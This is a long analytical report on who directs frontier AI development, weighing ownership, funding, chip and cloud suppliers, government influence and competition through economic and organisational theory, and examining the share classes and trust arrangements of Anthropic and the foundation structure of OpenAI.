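# Who directs frontier AI: ownership, funding, state influence and control of data

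## What it means to direct advanced AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. About ten companies in the United States and China do most of the work of building them. Various people claim that these companies are steered by their owners, by their investors and chip suppliers, by a government, or by whoever holds the data. Judging those claims requires knowing what the companies need, who owns them and which decisions are in dispute.

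### What a frontier model takes

A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude learns in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of it. In reinforcement learning it tries answers and gets rewards for good ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

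Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learns. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and it accounts for most of the spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Of those expenses, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on running the models for customers, and the rest on staff and everything else. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

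Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only a tenth of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor who learns what worked can therefore repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, which makes money a less secure source of control than the totals suggest.

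Some developers also publish a model's learned parameters, called weights. Anyone with enough compute can then run and alter such an open-weight model, so the developer gives up most of its control over who uses it and how.

### The companies and their owners

According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, developers in the United States and China make the vast majority of leading models. Their owners vary widely in type. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

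| Company | Type of owner |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (US; ChatGPT) | The original non-profit foundation holds 26%; Microsoft and other investors hold large stakes |
| Anthropic (US; Claude) | Public shareholders since its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026; Amazon and Google hold large stakes |
| Google (US; Gemini) | Alphabet, a listed company under its founders' voting control |
| Meta (US; Llama) | Listed company under its founder's voting control |
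| xAI (US; Grok) | SpaceX, in which Elon Musk holds a voting majority |
| DeepSeek (China) | Start-up that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded with his fund's money |
| Alibaba (China; Qwen) | Listed technology company |
| Moonshot AI (China; Kimi) | Start-up with venture investors, Alibaba among them |
| MiniMax (China) | Listed company since January 2026 |
| Z.ai (China; GLM) | Listed company since January 2026 |

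The Chinese newcomers spend on a different scale. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half.

### Five decisions

Directing frontier AI means deciding which capabilities to pursue, how fast to develop them, what safety limits to apply, who may use the system, and what its developers train it to say. One person or body need not make all five decisions.

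How a developer allocates its compute shows most plainly which capabilities it has chosen to pursue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) put safety work at about 6% of the company's research compute in a sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true safety share may be higher. Anthropic also rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development in August, up from 1% in March, so AI that builds AI is evidently one of the capabilities the company is pursuing.

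Directing AI development includes deciding how fast it proceeds. Anthropic recently postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that it wants for work on security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that no outsider ever saw the November date. It concedes that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk, so some date probably did change. But the company makes the decision in private and supplies nearly all the evidence about it, which makes it hard for outsiders to check, as with most decisions inside these labs.

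In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common safety limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the idea but thought loss was a poor measure by itself. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* uses Kaplan's figures to show that a loss limit would have caught OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, although o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has considerable influence over whose models must stop first.

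Decisions about access can also set a company back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Such refusals come from the developer's training or filtering.

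### Who or what might decide

A determinant is a factor without which one of the five decisions would have been different. Writers on the subject propose four. Ownership is the most familiar, because shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Funding and supply matter because the labs spend more than they earn and buy chips and cloud services in concentrated markets. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI's main type of chip at 90% in 2023, and the combined share of the three largest cloud providers in their market at 74%. Compute itself is less concentrated, as Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most of it probably had less than half the world's AI compute. Governments can exert influence through laws, contracts, export licences and security agencies. Control of data might favour a company with exclusive sources, or one whose many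 users supply material for the next model.

These can overlap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, which would make the state an owner as well as a regulator.

The rival answer is that it hardly matters who is in charge, because competition or technical opportunity would force anyone in that position to make much the same choices. The OECD's figures give this some support. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at a given price rose from two to eight, and developers typically stay in that group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A lab that pauses for long can therefore expect to lose customers, whatever its owners think.

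Competition for staff works in a similar way. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, and he calls the strategy a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set its example, and that this pushes others to race too.

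Technical opportunity is harder to observe, but figures in ITHome's report offer a hint. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pretraining loss barely changed while the capability score rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's loss also barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, while its score rose from 127 to 149. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning raises capability without changing the loss. Two companies with quite different owners adopted the same technique, as one would expect if they chose it for its technical promise, though one may have copied the other.

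This evidence is more relevant to some of the five decisions than to others. The OECD's figures on price and performance make it plausible that competition sets the pace, but they provide almost no evidence about who decides how a model responds to political questions.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is a legal right to decide, through votes, board seats, vetoes or licensing powers. Effective control is the ability to get the decision one wants when others resist, whatever the legal position. OpenAI shows how much the two can differ. Its foundation may appoint and remove the company's directors, and through them the chief executive. But Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* points out that the two boards deliberately share many members. Many of those members joined after Altman was reinstated as chief executive, so we can't tell from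 the foundation's legal powers whether it would win a dispute with him.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why superiors often don't overrule their subordinates, even when they have the right to. In its model, the superior and the subordinate each try to find out which projects are worth doing, and each may fail. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could go badly wrong and the two of them want roughly similar things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board understands 20% of training decisions and the executives understand 90%. The executives would then decide 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and the board 20%, even though the board kept its full right to overrule them. In the remaining 8% of cases, nobody would have a proposal.

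Aghion and Tirole call this "real authority". It is weaker than effective control, since a board that informed itself could take it back. They expect more of it where superiors are overloaded, where decisions are urgent and where several superiors share the power to intervene. A frontier lab with a part-time board and a handful of large investors seems to fit that description.

Holding something a lab needs does not prove that the holder used it to steer the lab. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the large technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as massive but not controlling, and interprets them as hedges on the investors' own AI work. An investor who is hedging may want a return without trying to influence any of the five decisions. Similarly, Nvidia's market share shows that it could favour one lab over another, but showing that it did would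 require evidence of a decision that came out differently as a result.

### A test, and how it can mislead

Students of American city politics argued over the same problem in the 1950s and 1960s. One camp looked at who held important positions or had a reputation for power. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained that these writers had not examined specific decisions (as his critic Domhoff recounts in *Who Rules America?*). Dahl's study of New Haven traced who got proposals through or blocked them in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. According to Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl found that the most influential people were not the same in each area. A list of shareholders is evidence about positions, so it is a place to start looking for who influences decisions.

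A factor therefore counts as a determinant if its holder and others wanted different outcomes and the holder's outcome followed. It also counts if outcomes vary systematically with who holds it, for instance if founder-controlled labs regularly release models sooner than other labs of similar size and skill. That comparison is difficult because there are only about ten companies, and they differ in country, age and wealth as well as ownership.

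The conflict version also has difficulties, as the September 2026 argument over slowing down AI shows. Amodei called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed the fears as a hoax, according to Bloomberg's Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators. By 20 October Trump had endorsed a voluntary framework, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*. Amodei had not got his way, but a president, a rival lab and the main chip supplier had all wanted something close to this outcome, and inertia alone would also have resulted in no new law. The episode is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic could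 not set the terms, but it gives little indication of who did.

Public fights are also an unrepresentative sample of how control is exercised. Kastellec and Lax note that studying only the court cases that go to trial, and ignoring those that the parties settle, may produce a biased picture. Similarly, an investor who gets his way with one phone call leaves no public dispute to study. Counting only public fights could understate owners' power, because the strongest owners seldom need them. It could equally overstate that power, because nobody reports the ordinary weeks in which managers decide everything.

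Reverse causation can also make an investor's influence hard to judge. Microsoft gave OpenAI compute in exchange for a share of its profits, and OpenAI went on to build larger models. The compute may have led OpenAI to build them, or Microsoft may have backed a company that already planned to. Knowing when the plans were made helps a little, since a plan that was firm before the investor arrived is hard to attribute to the investor.

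The hardest cases are those in which owners never seem to act. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the owner to object, so no objection appears in the record. Baldwin traces this "rule of anticipated reactions" to the political scientist Carl Friedrich in 1937. Dahl first defined power as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do. In 1976, following his student Jack Nagel, he redefined it as one party's preferences leading to a change in another's behaviour. By that definition, an owner can have power without doing anything. But owners and managers may also agree for their own reasons. In that case the owner's wishes did not change the decision, although a different owner's might have. From outside, this looks the same as managers anticipating an objection.

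A claim of silent influence needs some evidence, such as a memo in which managers weigh the owner's likely reaction, or a change in conduct when the owner changes. Dahl (1958) warned in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* that assuming hidden control can make a theory impossible to disprove, because if the visible leaders do not seem to rule, one can always suppose a covert group behind them, and another behind that. Anthropic's listing may provide such evidence. The company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. If its delays for safety grow shorter now that public shareholders own the stock, and nothing else explains the change, that would be evidence of shareholder influence even if no shareholder had complained.

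## What theory predicts about owners, funders, states and competition

Whether Anthropic's new shareholders are likely to change its conduct depends on what owning a company lets someone do. Economists have a detailed theory of this. Sociologists of organisations argue instead that suppliers can matter more than owners, and others hold that competition leaves both owners and suppliers little choice.

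### Ownership as the right to decide the rest

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, begin with the difficulty of writing a contract that covers everything. They use the term residual rights of control for the rights over an asset that a contract does not list, and they define ownership as holding those rights. Suppose a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of copies and the book sells well. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

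The printer will probably agree, but can demand a large share of the profit, and people who foresee such demands invest less. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant beside a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant's owner wants low-ash coal, which the contract never mentioned, and the mine can charge heavily for the change because the plant has no cheap alternative. The plant's owner could have avoided this by buying the mine at the start. But the mine's manager would then have been an employee who needed permission to try out her ideas and might lose part of the gain from them, so she would have had less reason to come up with any. So who should own the mine depends on whose effort matters more.

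*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as a single power, the power to exclude people from an asset. In one example, a chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. The meals would be worth 240 to a tycoon, but the chef needs a yacht to cook on. If the skipper owns the yacht, all three must agree and split the gain equally, so the chef would get 80 and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns it, he can replace the skipper, so he and the chef split the gain between them. The chef then gets 120, which makes learning worthwhile. He caters to the tycoon without being ordered to, because the tycoon will decide whether he works.

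A frontier lab's assets include model weights, code, chips and customer contracts. An investment agreement can fix a share of the profits, but its drafters can hardly specify what to do about a capability nobody has seen yet. On this theory, the owner of the weights and machines decides what the contract leaves open, and researchers will shape their work to suit whoever can lock them out of those assets. Hart and Moore also distinguish control from a claim on profits, which an investor can buy by contract. We can therefore infer little about who makes the five decisions from a huge financial stake alone.

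The theory is weaker when most of the value lies in people who can leave. Hart concedes that the plant would gain little by buying the mine if the manager were indispensable, because she could demand an enormous raise for changing the coal. In an invented example, a research team and a lab's cluster together produce a model worth 100, and the team and the cluster's owner split equally whatever they gain by cooperating. If replacement staff could produce a model worth 80 on the same cluster, the team can claim only 10. If replacements could manage only 20, the team can claim 40, and if a rival would also pay the team 30 to move, its share rises to 55. The team might take some of its share as influence over decisions instead of money, for instance by insisting on a longer safety test.

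Two things might shift power back towards owners. First, labs spend most of their money on compute, and Hart (2018) notes in lecture slides that investors are better protected when physical assets matter more than the manager's own skills. But labs rent much of their compute, so a cloud provider may hold the power to lock people out. Second, Anthropic's estimates suggest that AI systems are taking over research work. If that continues, researchers will become easier to replace, and the owners of weights and chips should gain at their expense.

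The same theory predicts that a lab's funders will have most influence after a failed model or a cash shortage, and least during a boom. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which the manager keeps control in good times and the investor takes over in bad ones, when a manager might keep a failing project going for her own sake. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found similar terms in real venture-capital deals, where investors often gained voting or board control if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and gave up most of their control if the company did very well.

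*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* challenges the theory's assumption that owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly. An asset has many attributes, and where measuring and policing them is costly, other people can capture some of them. This seems a serious problem for AI, because a rival can capture part of a model's value through distillation, training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Inside the lab, a poorly informed board, like the one Aghion and Tirole describe, has a similar problem.

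Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more basic objection. They argued that people who can foresee their possible payoffs can often write a good contract even if they can't describe the events that would produce them. Residual rights would then explain much less. Lawrence University's *Nobel Prize Agency* quotes an economist who says that Hart has since written no papers using residual rights to explain an actual policy or fact. Hart still presented the theory in his Nobel lecture. The objection is probably weaker for frontier AI than for coal, since AI's payoffs are about as hard to foresee as the events that would produce them.

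### Supplying what a company cannot do without

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person. He measured A's power over B by how much of B's resistance A could overcome, on any matter. That power equals B's dependence on A, which grows with how much B wants what A can provide and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere.

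In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed this into a theory of companies called resource dependence. According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik argue that a company is more dependent when the resource is important, the supplier has more discretion over it and there are fewer alternatives. Every company needs electricity, for example, but the electricity company has little power over its customers because it can't simply refuse to supply them. A resource that costs very little can still be critical if the company could not function without it. An export licence may be such a resource, and controlling it is one way for a government to gain power over a lab without owning any of it.

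Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab earns 100 a month and pays its only cloud provider 50. The provider asks it to drop a product that competes with the provider's own, which would cost the lab 20. If the lab refuses, it may lose its compute and its whole profit of 50, so it gives in. Now suppose three providers share the work equally, and if one withdraws, the other two can take over its load for an extra 6. The lab will refuse the same request, because 6 is less than 20. In Emerson's terms, the single provider has a power of 50 over the lab, and each of the three has a power of 6.

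This depends on spare capacity. If the other two providers are full, the lab loses a third of its profit, about 17, which is nearly enough to make it comply. If all three rent out the same manufacturer's chips, much of the power has shifted to the manufacturer. A provider may also need a very large customer as much as the customer needs it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as moving from exclusivity towards such mutual dependence.

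The theory recommends finding more suppliers. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) summarise its advice to managers as choosing the least constraining tactic that will reduce their dependence. They rank alternative suppliers as less constraining than alliances, and alliances as less constraining than giving the supplier a board seat or merging with it. OpenAI has behaved roughly as they would expect. In *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, Groza (2025) describes how OpenAI started with Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider and began adding others in 2024. The business site Quartz called the resulting freedom of choice "leverage".

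Pfeffer and Salancik, as quoted in Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008), also say that outsiders who control a company's critical resources can affect its decisions by influencing who gets the top jobs. They add that giving in to one demand tends to invite more. If they are right, a supplier's influence on a lab should show in who runs it, even when the supplier never comments on a model.

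Nienhüser judges the theory to be well confirmed, but Davis and Cobb are more cautious. Much of the early evidence came from comparing whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the companies in them. Pfeffer and Salancik reported, for instance, that how many directors competitors shared depended on how concentrated their industry was. US law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, so the finding probably reflects broad industry categories that lumped drug makers with paint makers. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) recalls that Pfeffer himself complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than "an appealing metaphor". The most awkward gap for AI, which Nienhüser points out, is that the theory lists ways to comply or resist without predicting which a company will choose.

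### Which technology is worth building

Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change starts from inventors' incentives. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), he models inventors who can improve tools either for skilled workers or for unskilled ones. The profit from the first kind of tool relative to the second is

(p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

where H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, p_H and p_L are the prices of what each group makes, and β is labour's share of income. A larger group is a larger market for tools, but it also produces more, which lowers the price of its goods. If the two groups can substitute for each other easily enough, the size of the market wins and inventors favour the group that has grown. Acemoglu used this to explain why new technology favoured graduates after their numbers rose.

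A government could change which capability an AI lab pursues by paying for it, without regulating the lab or buying a share. For example, a lab with one large training budget could build either a coding agent worth $2,000 a year to each of 5 million programmers or a tutor worth $50 a year to each of 100 million pupils. The agent would bring in $10 billion and the tutor $5 billion, so the lab would build the agent. If a government paid an extra $60 for each pupil, the tutor would bring in $11 billion and the lab would switch.

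Real labs don't know these figures in advance, and Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think the beliefs of powerful people therefore matter a lot. One of the main examples in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who after his success at Suez persuaded investors that Panama, too, needed a sea-level canal without locks. The attempt killed more than 20,000 people and ruined many investors. Acemoglu and Johnson see a similar fixation among AI developers, who in their view put too much effort into replacing people and too little into making them more useful.

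The theory predicts that paying customers and subsidies will largely determine which capabilities labs pursue, and that leaders' beliefs will guide the choice where profits are uncertain. Labs' focus on coding agents fits this prediction, since programmers are expensive. But coding also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether a program works, so labs might have started there even if their customers had been poorer.

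### When competition overrides everyone

A table with made-up payoffs shows how competition could lead two owners with different values to do the same thing. Companies A and B can each hold back for safety or race ahead. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Suppose A has a cautious owner whose dislike of racing subtracts half a point whenever A races. Racing is still better for A, by 3.5 to 3 if B holds back and by 1.5 to 1 if B races, so from outside A looks the same as a company whose owner doesn't care.

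An owner who subtracts more than one point will hold back, whatever B does. The argument then depends on selection, with A shrinking until it no longer matters, which could take a long time if A is rich. Scott and Davis, in a textbook on organisations, quote Pfeffer and Salancik's remark that growth provides a cushion against failure, and a company with that cushion can afford to act on some principles. Anthropic's delay of Mythos seems to have been costly, but the company survived it.

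The argument also fails if being alone in front is worth less than the table assumes. If each 4 is replaced with 2.8, A does best by copying B. Both hold back if each expects the other to, and both race if each expects a race, so the outcome depends on what each believes about its rival. AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025) objects that talk of artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people across most tasks, lends AI "a veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it another will. Where the payoffs look like this, such talk could start a race just by convincing everyone that one is inevitable.

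Companies that compete repeatedly can also punish each other for racing. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that each company holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that races first gets 4 in that round and 2 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round. Holding back is therefore worthwhile as long as each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when labs decide their pace in private, and more difficult with ten labs than with two.

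A government could stop the race by fining racers more than one point, if it were willing to. But governments may also be racing each other. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. Yet it also reports that the European Union kept building its regulatory framework that year and that individual American states took over as the main US regulators, so competition between governments evidently left them some room to differ.

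Finally, the argument applies only to decisions that affect who wins. If a developer would lose few customers whatever political answers its chatbot gave, the owner is free to choose those answers despite competition.

### States and companies as each other's allies

In the models so far, the state mainly supplies rules, money or permits. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) object to the assumption that governments and AI companies are always fighting over a fixed amount of power. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side's actions, and sort cases by which side acts and whether the other ends up stronger or weaker.

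| Who acts | Effect on the other | Typical means | Their main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Strengthens companies | Subsidies, lighter rules, priority for chips and energy | US policy in Trump's second term |
| State | Weakens companies | Fines, audits, antitrust, export controls | The EU's digital and AI laws |
| Company | Strengthens the state | Surveillance, military tools, censorship | DeepSeek in China |
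| Company | Weakens the state | Lobbying, threats to relocate, secrecy about models | Meta and foreign political interference |

DeepSeek's case is the most relevant to frontier AI, because Chinese rules require its outputs to agree with "core socialist values", which directly affects what the company trains its models to say. The EU case concerns safety limits and disclosure. Much of the Meta case is about Russian operators using a social network to reach American voters, which is hard to connect with any of the five decisions. In the American case, Singh and Reuel at one point mistakenly describe the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project as an investment by the US Department of Energy, though elsewhere they call it a partnership of companies including OpenAI and SoftBank. If the money is private, the case shows a government encouraging companies more than funding them.

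One government can also act in more than one of these ways towards the same company. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that Anthropic became the first frontier lab authorised to put its models on classified US networks in July 2025, and that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Both events are consistent with the framework, but it would not have predicted either.

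Singh and Reuel admit that they don't measure how much power companies and states gain or lose, that their cases come mainly from the United States, China and the EU between 2023 and 2025, and that they often can't tell whether a company meant to weaken a state. They also leave out later effects. A company that supplies a government with surveillance tools strengthens it at first, but the government may come to rely on those tools to rule. Pfeffer and Salancik would then expect the company to start making demands on the government.

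### Observations that would separate the theories

A change of owner would be the cleanest test of these theories. If control of a lab changed while its suppliers, customers and rivals stayed the same, Grossman, Hart and Moore would expect its decisions to change, at least if the lab could replace its staff. Acemoglu and Johnson would expect the same if the new owner held different beliefs. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect much less change, as would anyone who thinks competition determines a lab's decisions.

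Pfeffer and Salancik would expect suppliers that own no shares in a lab to get their way on matters their contracts never mention, and to lose that influence once the lab finds alternatives. The coal mine in Hart's example also exploits a gap in its contract, but it gets a higher price. So if a cloud provider used its position to change a lab's safety limits or delay a model, that would be better evidence for resource dependence than an expensive contract.

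If competition sets the pace of AI development, a lab should slow down when its rivals slow down or fall well behind, whoever owns it. A lab that kept up its pace without close rivals would be evidence against this view. Labs that sell to the same customers should also build similar products. Lasting differences between labs of similar skill and wealth would suggest that their leaders' beliefs matter, as Acemoglu and Johnson claim.

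The theories also disagree about profit. According to Davis and Cobb, resource dependence theorists think power often matters more than profit in a company's strategy. A lab that paid well over the market rate for its own data centres, purely to escape a supplier, would fit that view, whereas under strict competition the extra cost should put the lab at a disadvantage. But the lab might also be paying to avoid a hold-up later, which Hart would regard as a sensible investment. Distinguishing these motives would require knowing what the lab's managers, when they approved the spending, expected the supplier to do.

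## What company documents say about control

Private companies seldom publish the agreements that determine who controls them. Anthropic had to publish most of its own in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California required it to make written commitments when it restructured in 2025. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed companies, so they must disclose who holds their voting power. These documents are good evidence of formal control. Some also contain supply and loan contracts, which resource dependence theorists would examine first.

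### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, by the time its share sale closed on 20 November. They got a claim on the company's profits but little say in running it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, and the public could buy only Class A.

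| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
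| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals and in the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Class A holders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. An investor who bought 15% of all Class A shares would have about 7.5% of the votes (0.15 × 49.9%), and the founders could still outvote an investor who bought every Class A share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become Class A shares, and the buyer divides the same 49.9% with the other Class A holders.

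The founders also hold Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million for each of them, including some stock options, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* points out that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over Class F. Hart and Moore distinguish control from a claim on profits, and the two are rarely this clearly separate in practice.

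The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders directs the whole Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs the support of three others. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and a proposal backed by 60% of Class A votes would pass. Outside investors could therefore settle a question on which the founders were evenly split. The share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes.

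### What the trust can do

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees must have no financial interest in the company. In late October the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

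*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive. But the board can, and the trust can replace four directors with people more willing to do so. This would be slow, and the trust couldn't be sure of the result because the new directors would have to use their own judgement.

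The trust and the founders can probably each block a sale of Anthropic, since a merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The trust hasn't always used its powers in full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, sets out who had elected each director as of 7 October, before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled only three of its four seats because it had not replaced a director who resigned in May. That left three directors elected by shareholders and three by the trust, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break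 a tie. So for about five months the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but its appointees could not outvote the others. Nothing suggests that the board split in this way.

### How others can overrule the trust

Before the listing, investors could remove the trust more easily, at least on paper. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how its power would grow until it elected most of the board. But a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, according to a paper that Fortune covered in June 2026. A forum writer called loops could not find this override in the company's charter, which allowed Class T stock to be converted only with the trust's consent. The writer inferred that the override must be in the trust's private agreement.

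Anthropic then filed its trust and founder agreements with the registration statement. From a close reading of the statement, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to the founders and employees.

The employees presumably act through Class E shares, which give them a vote on specified protections. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses these shares. Researchers can already bargain by threatening to leave, but they would lose their Class E vote if they left for a rival.

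Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that when Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board in any one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, and worries that its members are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained Class T, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

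These provisions leave the directors a lot of discretion. They must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite these considerations to defend either a fast release or a long delay. The duty probably does more to protect directors who give up profit for safety than to force any director to do so.

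### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI recapitalised and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant for further shares if the company reached a valuation milestone, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received 27%, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Completes Corporate Restructuring*.

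Microsoft has a larger stake than the foundation, but the foundation controls the board through a separate class of stock. OpenAI calls this stock Class N, a name Anthropic uses for stock with no ordinary votes. Under the undertakings that the California Department of Justice (2025) published, the foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the foundation holds this stock, and only the foundation's board can decide to give it up. Microsoft's stake therefore doesn't let it choose any directors. Any influence it has must come from other sources, such as its contracts or OpenAI's need for its computers.

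The undertakings call the foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. Someone else might therefore also be able to remove a director, but only the foundation could choose the replacement.

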